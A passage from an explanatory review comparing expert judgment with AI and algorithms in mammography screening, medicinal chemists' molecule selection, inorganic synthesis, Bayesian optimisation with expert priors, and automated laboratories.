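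Doctors did not clearly improve on the AI in either trial, which gives Emanuel and Khosla some support. But the trials used written cases, which already contain the observations that a doctor would have to make. The trials therefore bear mainly on whether doctors should have the final say, not on whether they should gather the information.

### How a Swedish trial divided the work

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence that radiologists and AI can work well together, because it was large and involved real patients. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI helped decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

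Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the images without the marks before looking again with them. If a woman's score was in the highest 1%, they were to call her back for more tests unless the AI had made an obvious mistake.

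Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The number of readings fell by 44% with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

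As in the policy that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, the AI's score determined how much human attention a case received. But a radiologist still read every examination and could see the score. The rule for the highest 1% also set a strict standard for overriding the AI, much like Meehl's broken leg example. Any of these features, or better software, might explain why AI helped here and not in the chest X-ray experiment. The trial tested them all together, so it can't show which one mattered.

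It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show that doctors and AI together do better than the AI alone. Another Swedish study did test the AI alone. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that the AI alone performed on par with two radiologists, as did one radiologist and an AI reading independently.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% mostly reflects additional cancers found at screening. The researchers calculated each percentage by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the "interval cancers", which doctors diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening was due. The AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and about 82 interval cancers, while the other group had 262 and about 93. So the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, and the difference in interval cancers could be due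 to chance. Most of the additional cancers would probably have gone unnoticed at least until the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and 23 of the 76 were still confined to where they started.

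## How reliable are medicinal chemists' rejections of proposed molecules?

Medicinal chemists, who design and choose molecules that might become drugs, rarely find out that they were wrong to reject one, because rejected molecules usually aren't made. Radiologists, by comparison, eventually learn about some of the cancers they miss, because patients come back with symptoms. Since chemists' rejections are hard to check, researchers have mostly studied whether chemists agree with one another and with their own earlier decisions. Agreement can't prove that a rejection was right, but if a chemist accepts a molecule one week and rejects it the next for the same purpose, one of those decisions must have been wrong.

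### Where chemists turn molecules down

Drug discovery often starts with a search for "hits", molecules that act at least weakly on a chosen protein. Some companies search among fragments, which are very small molecules that chemists can build up into larger ones. A search can produce more hits than a team can pursue, so chemists drop some of them. In each round of lead optimisation that follows, the team designs variants of a promising molecule, makes and tests some of them, and analyses the results. According to *Back to the future of lead optimization* (Mas, Filoche-Rommé and colleagues, 2026), a round typically takes one to three months, and teams think of new molecules much faster than they can make and test them. Teams therefore reject some molecules in every round, whether people or software proposed them.

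A molecule that acts strongly on its target can still fail as a drug because of its absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET). These properties describe whether the drug gets into the blood, where it goes in the body, how the body breaks it down and gets rid of it, and what harm it does. *Conception moléculaire par IA multitâche et exploration chémographique* (Llompart, 2025), a doctoral thesis partly supervised at the drug company Sanofi, cites estimates that about 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical development because of problems with efficacy or safety.

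Improving one property often makes another worse, so the choice of molecule depends on how much each property matters. Mas and colleagues rate each property on a scale that runs from just above 0 to 1, and combine the ratings in a weighted geometric mean. For a past Sanofi project on blood clotting, they gave potency three times the weight of solubility. Leaving out the project's third property, the formula is

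desirability = (potency³ × solubility)^(1/4)

Suppose molecule A rates 0.9 for potency and 0.3 for solubility, and molecule B rates 0.5 and 0.8. If each molecule's score is the weighted geometric mean of its ratings, and potency has three times the weight of solubility, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.56. With equal weights, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.63, so B ranks first. Two chemists who agree on every fact about two molecules can therefore choose differently without either being mistaken.

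### Chemists use fewer criteria than they think

Kutchukian and colleagues asked 19 doctoral-level chemists at Novartis which fragments they would be willing to follow up if a screening experiment had identified them. The chemists judged about 3,700 fragments in eight batches over two months. They saw each fragment's structure, its number of atoms and an estimate of how readily it dissolves in fat, but no biological results.

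The researchers then trained two kinds of statistical model to predict each chemist's choices from 14 types of property, such as size, polarity and the arrangement of rings. One kind needed only one or two types of property for 17 of the 19 chemists, and the other for 18. To check that the models weren't missing other types the chemists used, the researchers simulated choosers who used up to four types and made occasional errors. The models could identify all four.

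A rule based on a single type of property can still be fairly subtle. One chemist liked fragments with both a hydroxyl group and a certain kind of amine, but not if they also had a ring containing an atom such as nitrogen. This chemist generally disliked such rings but accepted them in fragments with a carboxylic acid, perhaps because the acid is a convenient place to attach something else.

When asked afterwards, the chemists said they had used an average of 8.1 types of property, about four times as many as the models needed to predict their choices. The properties they named had no systematic relation to the predictive ones. Size mattered most in one chemist's choices, but that chemist did not mention it, even though the number of atoms was on the screen. Another wrote down criteria before starting and followed the ones about rings but not several others. A third reported sometimes trusting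 a "gut feeling", and a model could predict that chemist's choices too.

Some of this gap may have explanations other than self-deception. Novartis had already filtered the fragments for solubility, undesirable chemical groups and general attractiveness. A chemist might have checked every fragment for reactive groups and never found one, so the check would not have affected any choices. Properties also overlap. Larger molecules tend to have more rings, for example, so a model might need only two properties to reproduce the choices of someone who looked at five. Even so, the chemist who left out size gave a misleading account of their decisions.

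### How much do chemists disagree?

Kutchukian and colleagues included 227 fragments in more than one batch to see whether chemists would repeat their decisions. They scored agreement from 0 to 1, counting both shared acceptances and shared rejections. Chemists averaged 0.52 when compared with themselves and 0.28 when compared with one another.

The chemists agreed with one another less than two people would if they tossed a coin for every fragment. The coin tossers would score about 0.33, because they would agree on accepting a quarter of the fragments and at least one of them would accept three quarters. The same is true of rejections.

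This disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers gave no guidance on how many fragments to accept and the chemists accepted very different numbers. The strictest accepted 7% and the most lenient 97%. Even if these two had ranked every fragment in the same order, they would have agreed on only 10% of them, the 7% that both accepted and the 3% that both rejected. Chemists who said they selected only the best fragments accepted 13% on average, while those who said they excluded only the worst accepted 61%.

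The chemists also had real differences of taste. The arrangement of rings was the best single predictor of eight chemists' choices, but they did not all like the same arrangements. One favoured fragments with one or two separate rings, while another disliked these and preferred three fused rings.

At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of fragments, rejecting 7% and accepting 1%. Kutchukian and colleagues suggest that chemists may remember bad experiences with molecules better than good ones. If so, chemists' rejections might deserve more trust than their acceptances.

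However, the same pattern could arise simply because the chemists rejected more fragments than they accepted. The average chemist rejected 55% and accepted 45%, so a 75% vote to reject is 20 percentage points above the average, while a 75% vote to accept is 30 points above it. If 19 chemists had each accepted 45% of fragments at random, at least 15 of them would have agreed to reject about 2.8% of the fragments and to accept about 0.3%, an even more lopsided ratio than the real one. The chemists agreed more often than chance would predict, so they shared some standards. But the results don't show that they were better at recognising bad fragments than good ones.

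Shared standards can also be mistaken. Kutchukian and colleagues mention an argument that drug developers today would consider aspirin and paracetamol unsuitable.

### Bias, tacit skill or sensible simplification?

Ignoring information can improve predictions, so relying on one or two properties isn't necessarily a failure of expertise. Kutchukian and colleagues cite a comparison of simple rules with multiple regression on 20 prediction tasks, from fish fertility to fuel consumption. Multiple regression is a standard statistical method that weighs every available clue. One simple rule counted the clues in favour of each option, and another used only the most reliable clue that distinguished the options. Regression fitted the existing data better, but the simple rules predicted new cases better, because regression had also fitted accidental patterns in the data. Chemists could easily learn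 accidental patterns too, because they see few projects through to the end.

A simple rule only has this advantage if people choose the right clue and apply the rule consistently. The formulas that beat clinicians in the research Meehl started were often simple, but they always gave the same answer for the same case. The chemists' overlap of 0.52 with their own earlier choices suggests that they relied on few clues, as a simple rule does, but applied them less consistently.

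It is harder to say whether the chemists chose the right clues. Chemists with opposite tastes in rings can't both be right about which rings generally make better drugs, but both may have chosen good starting points, because many different molecules can lead to a drug for the same target. A chemist who has spent years working with fused rings may do better by starting with one. Choosing it would then be a form of tacit skill, and how good the choice was would depend on who was going to develop the molecule.

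This defence works better for choosing a molecule than for rejecting one. A chemist's preference for starting elsewhere is a good reason to pick a different fragment for their own project, but a poor reason to stop a colleague or an AI system from pursuing a molecule that the chemist would have handled less well. Kutchukian and colleagues could not test how many of the rejections were mistaken because they had no measure of which fragments would have succeeded, and they left that comparison to future studies.

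### Choosing between two molecules

A decade later, another Novartis group tried to avoid the problem of some chemists being stricter than others by asking a simpler question. For *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, published in 2023, chemists saw two molecules side by side and chose which one to follow up. Chemists can make this choice even if they like almost every molecule or almost none.

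Before the main study, 9 chemists judged 200 pairs of molecules, and 14 judged another 200 in a second round. In each round, 20 pairs appeared twice. The researchers measured agreement using kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of answers, and Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among a larger group. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. When people choose between two equally popular options, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa can be converted into a share of matching choices.

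| Comparison | Kappa | Approximate share of matching choices |
|---|---|---|
| A chemist with themselves | 0.60 and 0.59 | 80% |
| Different chemists, first round | 0.40 | 70% |
| Different chemists, second round | 0.32 | 66% |
| Coin tossing | 0 | 50% |

Chemists disagreed with each other on 30% to 34% of pairs, but much of this may be inconsistency rather than difference of opinion. Even with the same underlying preferences, each chemist would have chosen differently about 20% of the time on seeing a pair again, and two chemists would have disagreed about as often. Only the remaining 10 to 14 percentage points need another explanation, such as different experience.

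The self-agreement figures are rough because each chemist judged only 20 repeated pairs per round. One chemist repeated every choice in both rounds, while another had a kappa of 0.16 in the second. Some chemists may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

Agreement between chemists may have fallen in the second round because the task got harder. Some chemists had complained about having to choose between two molecules that both contained groups known to be toxic, so the researchers filtered out molecules with problematic groups. This would also have removed pairs in which only one molecule had an obvious fault, which were probably the easiest to agree on. Similarly, when a company's software screens out the worst AI proposals before chemists see them, the chemists judge only the harder cases, and their rejections will look less consistent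 even if their skill hasn't changed.

### A model of chemists' taste

In the main study, 35 chemists made more than 5,000 choices, and the researchers used them to train a model called MolSkill. It works like the rating system for chess players, with molecules as the players. A neural network gives each molecule a score, and the difference between two scores determines the chance that a chemist will prefer one molecule to the other. Written so that a higher score is better, the formula is

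P(chemist prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the network's scores until these probabilities fit the chemists' choices. Because the scores depend on a molecule's structure, the network can also rate molecules that no chemist has seen. After each 1,000 answers, the researchers picked new pairs for which the model's predictions were least certain.

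They used AUROC, called AUC in the radiology experiment, to measure how well the model ranked the chemists' choices. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. MolSkill's score rose from about 0.6 with 1,000 pairs to over 0.74 with 5,000, and was still improving when the data ran out.

No model could reach an AUROC close to 1 on this task, because the researchers treated all 35 chemists as a single judge and the chemists contradicted themselves on a fifth of pairs. The model's AUROC of 0.74 therefore suggests that it learned a good part of what the chemists had in common.

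MolSkill's scores had correlations below 0.4 with every standard computed property the researchers checked, including a widely used measure of how drug-like a molecule is. Each property therefore accounts for less than 16% of the variation in the scores. The researchers conclude that chemists consider aspects of molecules that the standard measures leave out.

### Predicting a preference does not show that it is right

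Low correlations between the chemists' preferences and standard measures don't show that the preferences are right. The preferences could equally reflect a widespread prejudice or a valuable insight, and researchers would need to know how the molecules performed in the laboratory to tell which.

The researchers tested whether MolSkill could distinguish approved drugs from molecules that a computer had generated by combining atoms in every permitted way. It did this much better than the standard drug-likeness formula. Part of the advantage came from size, since the generated molecules were much smaller than most drugs, and neither method did much better than chance at identifying the very smallest drugs. A more basic problem is that chemists chose to make every approved drug, so a model of their taste should identify these molecules even if that taste has little to do with which ones succeed.

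MolSkill gives low scores to phenols and free acids, although paracetamol is a phenol and aspirin has a free acid group. Each group's score is an average over the molecules that contain it, so a molecule with a low-scoring group can still score well. The low scores may reflect sound experience, because both groups can cause problems in the body. But a laboratory that used these group scores as a strict filter would sometimes discard useful molecules.

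Novartis researchers already use MolSkill to filter large sets of molecules, including those designed by AI, without a chemist examining each one. The filter removes the inconsistency of human rejections, but it also applies the same preferences to tens of thousands of molecules at once. A mistaken preference could therefore do more damage than it would if held by one chemist, whose colleagues might disagree. The chemists who supplied the preferences answered a deliberately vague question, with no target protein or test results to consider.

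The risk is greater if a company treats chemists' preferences as facts about molecules. In *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery* (2025), Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues asked three experts to rate 150 AI-generated molecules meant to bind to a dopamine receptor in the brain. One expert rejected many that looked "odd" compared with molecules known to work. Another cared mainly about how easy the molecules would be to make, and the third also considered stability and how readily a molecule dissolves in fat.

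The researchers converted the ratings into likes and dislikes and added them to the training data of the model that predicted whether a molecule would bind. If an expert disliked a molecule because it was hard to make, the model could therefore be trained to predict that it would not bind, even though difficulty of synthesis is separate from binding. Two of the three experts also said they had no particular knowledge of this receptor. All three gave considerable weight to binding, but the screen showed them the AI's estimate of it. Their approval may partly have reflected that estimate, so using it as new evidence would count the estimate twice.

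Nahal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find out which properties each of three experts used, and its results matched the experts' explanations of their reasoning. This seems to contradict the finding that chemists describe their criteria badly, but it is weak evidence that chemists generally know why they reject molecules. The researchers chose to judge the model by how well it matched those explanations, and the three experts co-wrote the paper. With only 150 molecules, the researchers also fitted and assessed the model on the same data.

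Models trained on laboratory results have a related weakness, because chemists chose which molecules to make and test. For example, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 perspective article, reports that when researchers looked for the features that distinguished bitter compounds from others, the top results were pieces of sugar rings. Many natural products are bitter and also contain sugars, so the pattern was real in the data but did not explain the bitterness. A chemist who rejected a molecule recommended because of such a pattern could well be right. According to the article, similar patterns are common in chemical data and usually harder to spot.

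### Why groups do better than individuals

A study at Sanofi comes closer to testing whether chemists are right, because it compared the accuracy of their judgments with that of an AI model. Llompart describes how 92 researchers from different scientific backgrounds gave anonymous opinions on compounds at a late stage of lead optimisation. The team combined their answers into a group judgment on each ADMET question and compared it with an AI model it had developed in parallel.

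The group did better than individuals, and it beat the AI on every ADMET property except inhibition of hERG, a potassium channel in heart cells. Drugs that block hERG can disturb the heartbeat and even cause sudden death, and *Assay2Mol* describes this as one of the side effects that most often make drugs fail. On hERG, the AI was better, and pooling people's opinions brought no significant gain.

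Groups of 10 to 20 people were large enough, and adding more made no difference to the success rate. A standard formula for averages shows why. Suppose each person makes a numerical prediction, with an average squared error of σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The average of n predictions then has a squared error of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as the group grows because people's accidental errors cancel out, but the first term stays the same because it comes from errors they share. If ρ is 0.3, a group of ten has 37% of one person's squared error, a group of 20 has about 34%, and a group of 92 still has 31%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first ten or so people.

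Pooling therefore helps most when people are inconsistent, as Novartis's chemists were, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. If most of the Sanofi researchers judged hERG by the same rule of thumb, they would have gone wrong on the same molecules, and a larger group would have repeated the error. This could explain the hERG result, though the property may also just be hard to judge from a structure.

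The same reasoning explains why Llompart found that people and AI could complement each other. If a group and a model are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their predictions halves the squared error. The gain is smaller if the model learned from the same experience as the people.

The reliability of a team's rejections also depends on how it combines its members' judgments. The average chemist in the fragment study accepted 45% of fragments. If three such chemists judged independently and each had a veto, only 9% of fragments would survive, compared with about 43% under a majority vote. Real chemists share some standards, so the gap would be smaller in practice. Still, if everyone has a veto, a single inconsistent judgment can eliminate a molecule, whereas a majority vote cancels out some of the inconsistency. Kutchukian and colleagues recommended relying on two or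 three chemists with different backgrounds when choosing starting points, so that one person's taste would not dominate.

The advantage in the Sanofi result belonged to the chemists as a group, so it doesn't support an individual chemist's veto. The result also dates from 2024, and current AI models may be more accurate. The researchers could score answers only for compounds that somebody had already made, so the study provides little evidence about the ones that chemists had rejected earlier.

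### The missing experiment

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have synthesized a random sample of the AI-proposed drug molecules that chemists had rejected and compared them with accepted ones. Few studies compare chemists with current AI models at all. In the small blinded test mentioned at the start, chemists could not reliably tell an AI agent's molecules from real ones, but the test measured whether the molecules looked plausible, not whether chemists could pick the better drug. *Individual and collective human intelligence in drug design*, an earlier study, compared people with automatic design programs, but the task was to find predetermined molecules, scored by similarity to the target.

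Mas and colleagues took a cheaper approach and replayed four past Sanofi projects on a computer. The largest covered 1,015 compounds made over six years. In each round, an algorithm chooses only from the compounds that the team made around that time. It then receives the test results for its choices and updates its predictions. If it finds the project's best compounds after choosing only half of all the compounds, the team could perhaps have made fewer.

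This method can identify a team's unnecessary acceptances but not its mistaken rejections because, as Mas and colleagues note, they have no data on compounds that the teams designed but never tested. An algorithm that would have chosen an excellent compound the chemists rejected gets no credit for it. The comparison therefore favours the chemists in one important respect, and the researchers present it as a way to compare selection methods rather than as a verdict on them.

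Running two real projects in parallel, one with chemists choosing the molecules and one with software choosing them, would avoid this problem, but Mas and colleagues consider it costly and difficult even with automated synthesis. Distrust of AI makes the evidence even scarcer. One drug designer told Dong and colleagues that AI-recommended molecules need "extremely strong proof", because collaborators would otherwise be reluctant to make them. A company that demands more proof for an AI's ideas than for its chemists' own will make fewer of the AI's borderline molecules, and its records will not show whether the extra suspicion was justified.

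## Do materials scientists choose experiments better than algorithms?

Nobody seems to have synthesized a random sample of the drug molecules that chemists turned down, but researchers at Haverford College ran a similar test on crystals in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019). They studied metal oxides that chemists grow in sealed vessels of hot water, using an organic molecule called an amine to shape the crystal. Different amines give different structures, so chemists looking for new materials have good reason to try many, but they mostly used the same ones. A public database held 5,010 of these structures, made with 415 amines, and the 70 most common amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures.

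### Popular ingredients did not work better

Chemists might prefer those amines because they are cheaper, easier to buy or more likely to form crystals. To check, Jia and colleagues chose 27 popular amines and 28 that were rare in the database or missing from it, all sold by major suppliers. Prices did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers planned ten reactions for each amine, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random, and reported 548 random experiments. The students who scored the crystals did not know which amines were popular.

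At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that popular amines work better. A chemist who rejected an unfamiliar amine as unlikely to crystallise would probably have been following the field's habits.

The group's own notebooks showed a similar habit. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions of one type, almost all at pH 8, the value in the published recipe. That was a sensible choice, because the random reactions, which ranged from about pH 1 to pH 8, succeeded more often at the higher values, but they also worked at many others.

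Repeating a choice is sometimes justified. Jia and colleagues mention an additive that appears in 36% of records of protein crystals although its true success rate is 59%, so protein researchers may be using it too little. Joshua Schrier and Alexander Norquist, who conceived the amine study, explain in *Rolling the dice again* that they changed one variable at a time in their earlier work so they could attribute any difference in the outcome to that variable. They now think this approach fails when there are 10 or 15 variables to explore.

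### What a model learns from chemists' habits

Jia and colleagues then trained some models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and others on 370 random ones. Both sets of reactions covered the same 37 amines. They tested the models on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines. The best model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time, and the best one trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time. Only 41 of the 110 reactions gave a good crystal, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time.

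The two models disagreed about 23 reactions, and each time the human-data model predicted failure and the random-data model predicted success. The random-data model was right 16 times. If both were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time, so the 23 cases are only modest evidence on their own. But the human-data model correctly predicted only 46% of the successful reactions, so a laboratory that followed it would have rejected more than half of them. The random-data model correctly predicted 85%.

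The researchers then ran 100 more reactions that only one of the models predicted would succeed, and the results were partly different. For two amines, both models had made such predictions, and the human-data model did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12 out of 20. For six other amines, only the random-data model had made such predictions, and at least one worked for each amine. Training on human choices may therefore have made the model fairly accurate for a small range of reactions but too likely to predict failure for the rest.

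The main test probably favoured the random-data model, because the 110 test reactions were random, like its training data. The gap might be smaller for the experiments that chemists usually plan. The human choices also came largely from students, so they are weak evidence of what an experienced chemist would do.

The random experiments also relied on chemists' knowledge. The researchers excluded alkaline conditions, in which the amines would not take up the protons they need, and amounts that might not dissolve. They drew at random from the remaining conditions, centring the draws on the published recipe. Schrier and Norquist do not think that random choice is the best method, "merely that it is better than relying on humans".

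### How Bayesian optimisation chooses an experiment

Random experiments are useful for mapping what works, but a laboratory that wants the single best recipe usually needs a method that finds it in fewer experiments. Many use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each experiment based on the results so far. A statistical model predicts the result of every untried experiment and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A formula called the acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score. The laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score, adds the result to the data and repeats the process.

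The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, according to Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*. For a quantity that the laboratory wants to increase, it is

expected improvement = (m − best) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (m − best) / s

Here m is the predicted result, s is its uncertainty and "best" is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

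Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. The model predicts 72% for experiment A, with an uncertainty of 1 point, and 65% for experiment B, with an uncertainty of 12 points. The expected improvement is 2.0 points for A and 2.7 for B, so the algorithm proposes B. A chemist might correctly object that B will probably do worse than the current recipe, but B also has a fair chance of doing much better. It is therefore hard to judge from one result whether such a proposal was sensible. An expert who rejects every experiment that looks likely to fail will also reject risky experiments that are worth running.

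### Engineers against algorithms in a chip-making game

To etch a deep, narrow hole in a computer chip with plasma, process engineers must choose the pressure, temperature, power, gas flows and several other settings. Testing one combination of settings in the real process costs about $1,000 and takes half a day, according to *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024). Keren Kanarik, Richard Gottscho and colleagues at Lam Research, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, simulated the process. In a 2023 study, they had people and Bayesian optimisation algorithms compete to reach a target at the lowest cost.

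The best engineer reached the target at a simulated cost of $105,000. The researchers stopped many of the algorithms' solo runs early because they were getting so expensive, but let one continue until it reached the target, at a cost of $739,000.

People and algorithms had trouble at different stages. In an interview for Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik said that the algorithms got lost at the start, when the range of possible recipes was widest. Engineers made quick progress there because they had a mental map of how such processes behave. This knowledge stopped helping near the target, where senior engineers, junior engineers and people with no training all changed one or two settings at a time, almost as if at random. The algorithms could adjust every setting at once. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Semiconductor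 Engineering's *Virtual Process Game To Benchmark Performance of Humans And Computers*, describes them as "far more cost-efficient" at this stage.

The researchers therefore had an engineer start the work and an algorithm finish it. The engineer handed over the data collected so far and a narrower range of settings to search. A run counted as a success if it reached the target for less than the best engineer had spent. With the earliest handover that Gottscho describes, 42% of runs succeeded, and with a later one, 99% did. At the best handover point, the cost fell to $52,000.

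An engineer who hands over to the algorithm too early leaves it with too little data, but waiting too long wastes money on fine-tuning by hand. Kanarik's team could identify the best moment only afterwards, and it varied with the engineer and the algorithm, but a wide range of handover points still saved money. Algorithms generally reached the target more cheaply when they took over from senior engineers, although they did just as well after one of the junior engineers.

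In this arrangement, the engineers limited where the algorithm could search but did not then approve its individual choices. That may have mattered, because Kanarik said that the algorithm's first moves after a handover were often strange, since it changed all the settings at once, and that engineers would need faith that it would eventually succeed. An engineer with a veto might well have refused those moves, even though nearly every run from the later handover point beat the best engineer. The engineers were good at deciding roughly where to look, which is what setting the range required, but experience did not seem to improve the judgments they would have needed to veto moves during fine-tuning.

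The game simulated one process, without the noise of real wafers. The algorithms also began with no knowledge of plasma or chemistry. A current AI model trained on the technical literature might choose better experiments at the start, so the engineers' early advantage could be smaller today. Kanarik said in 2023 that Lam was already using the approach on real processes with good results.

### Choosing half of the algorithm's proposals

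Chemists at the University of Glasgow could reject individual proposals from an algorithm. *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2019) describes their search for conditions under which a large cluster of molybdenum and cerium atoms forms crystals. In each of ten rounds, the algorithm proposed 20 experiments and a chemist picked 10 for an automated platform to run, rejecting the other half. For comparison, the algorithm and the chemists also each worked alone. Every run consisted of 100 experiments.

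They judged each approach by training a model on the data it had collected and testing the model's predictions on 989 experiments. The model was 75.6% accurate with data from the teams, 71.8% with data from the algorithm alone and 66.3% with data from chemists alone. The data that everyone started with already gave 66.5%, so by this measure the experiments chosen by chemists alone added nothing useful. Yet chemists improved the algorithm's results when they chose among its proposals, just as the emergency doctors had something to add to an algorithm that outperformed them overall.

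The evidence is thin because the study had only three teams, two algorithm runs and two chemists working alone. It also had no run with 10 of the 20 proposals picked at random. Choosing from a longer list might produce more varied experiments no matter how the choice is made, so part of the gain may not come from the chemists' judgment.

The chemists' explanations did not always match their choices. One said the amount of perchloric acid was important, but picked experiments spread fairly evenly across the acid levels. Another mentioned only the ratio of molybdenum to cerium, but made choices similar to those of a colleague who favoured more of the reducing agent. The Novartis chemists who judged fragments also gave incomplete accounts of their criteria.

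### Giving the algorithm an expert's beliefs

An expert can also influence the search without reviewing each proposal. In πBO, the method that Hvarfner and colleagues developed, the expert states in advance how likely each possible experiment is to be the best one. Statisticians call such a belief a prior. The algorithm then multiplies its usual score by the prior, with an exponent that shrinks over time:

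score = acquisition function × π^(β/n)

Here π is the expert's prior for that experiment, n is the current round number and β measures the expert's confidence in the prior. Suppose β is 2, and the expert thinks recipe A is 100 times as likely as recipe B to be the best. A's advantage is a factor of 100 in round 2, 2.5 in round 10 and 1.1 in round 100. The search shifts from relying on the expert to relying on the data, much as in the chip-making game, but gradually.

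The prior must be above zero everywhere, so the expert can discourage an experiment but cannot forbid it. Hvarfner and colleagues warn that a hard limit on the search can exclude important regions, a mistake that no amount of data will correct. They prove that πBO with expected improvement eventually converges at the usual rate regardless of the prior. On one task, tuning a deep learning program, πBO reached the same accuracy as leading alternatives 12.5 times as fast.

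Other methods let the expert veto the algorithm's suggestions. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure in which the expert sees the highest-scoring candidates and either selects one or rejects them all and suggests something else. If the expert rejects them, the algorithm receives the result of the expert's alternative but no results for the rejected candidates. The algorithm may propose similar candidates in the next round unless the new result changes its predictions.

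Experts may also reject a proposal because the algorithm has the wrong goal. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes BOARS, a system that lets an operator change the algorithm's goal during the experiment by voting measurements up or down.

### When the expert is wrong

A long-run guarantee is of limited use to a laboratory that can run only 50 experiments. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) offers a "no-harm guarantee" that even deliberately bad advice cannot make its method worse than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. But this guarantee also holds only in the long run, once the expert's influence has faded.

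Bad advice can do lasting damage in a short search. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) tested a version of πBO adapted to pursue several goals at once. With misleading priors, it failed to recover and finished with the worst results on most benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to how slowly the prior's influence fades. Their own method reduces that influence faster and recovered on most benchmarks, but a laboratory that uses it will also lose the benefit of good advice sooner.

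*HapBO* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which the researchers placed the prior exactly where results were worst. Their method did badly at first, then recovered better than all but one competing method. Tests with deliberately bad priors measure how much wrong advice harms performance, but not how often real experts give it.

In *DisCoMBO*, Seng, Wittelsbach and Kersting (2026) check the expert's advice against the data instead of waiting for its influence to fade. Before using a suggestion drawn from the expert's prior, their software scores how well the suggestion fits the pattern of the best results so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and discards it if the score falls below a threshold.

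This has a drawback if the expert knows something that isn't in the data. A low score can mean that nobody has tried anything similar, which is why Seng and colleagues use the same kind of score to measure uncertainty. The software might therefore discard an expert's good suggestion only because nobody has tested that region. A laboratory could reduce this risk by testing a few of the discarded suggestions.

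### Turning intuition into a rule

If an expert's intuition rests on measurable features, a model may be able to find them. *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for Materials Discovery* (2023), a preprint of work published in 2025, calls this "bottling" intuition. The researchers studied compounds in which some atoms form a flat square grid. A few of these are topological semimetals, whose electrons behave in unusual ways. Experts had already noticed that the tolerance factor, a simple ratio based on the crystal's structure, helps identify them.

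The researchers gave a statistical model data that experts had curated from measurements. The model rediscovered the tolerance factor, a rule the experts already used, and also identified hypervalency, a kind of bonding in which atoms share more electrons than the usual rules allow. The Novartis model described earlier learned which molecules chemists prefer, whereas this one learned to predict a property of the material, so others can check whether its rule is right. Still, experts chose the family of compounds and curated the data, so the rediscovery is not fully independent confirmation of their rule.

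Experts can also learn from the algorithm. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, published in 2026, describes an automated system that used Bayesian optimisation to grow films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. The researchers extracted a growth rule from the results. A person then used the resulting strategy to tune the temperature, power, argon flow and oxygen flow one after another, without an algorithm. After 58 runs, the films were almost as good as the algorithm's best. An expert who knows such a rule can use it to judge the next proposal, which is better than judging by how familiar the proposal looks.

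### Automated laboratories in 2026

Automated laboratories now combine robots, Bayesian optimisation and language models. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that sets up a search, leaves the routine choices to Bayesian optimisation and steps in when something needs interpreting. In 23 flow-chemistry experiments over five days, the agent raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59%. The agent's search cost less and used much less starting material than one directed by people.

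In another task, the agent had to find a liquid mixture whose droplets met a surface at an angle within 1° of 65°. The agent noticed and corrected a measurement fault during the run, got as close as 67.8° and concluded that the available ingredients probably could not reach the target. Scientists often cite the kind of practical judgment needed to recognise a faulty measurement as their advantage over AI.

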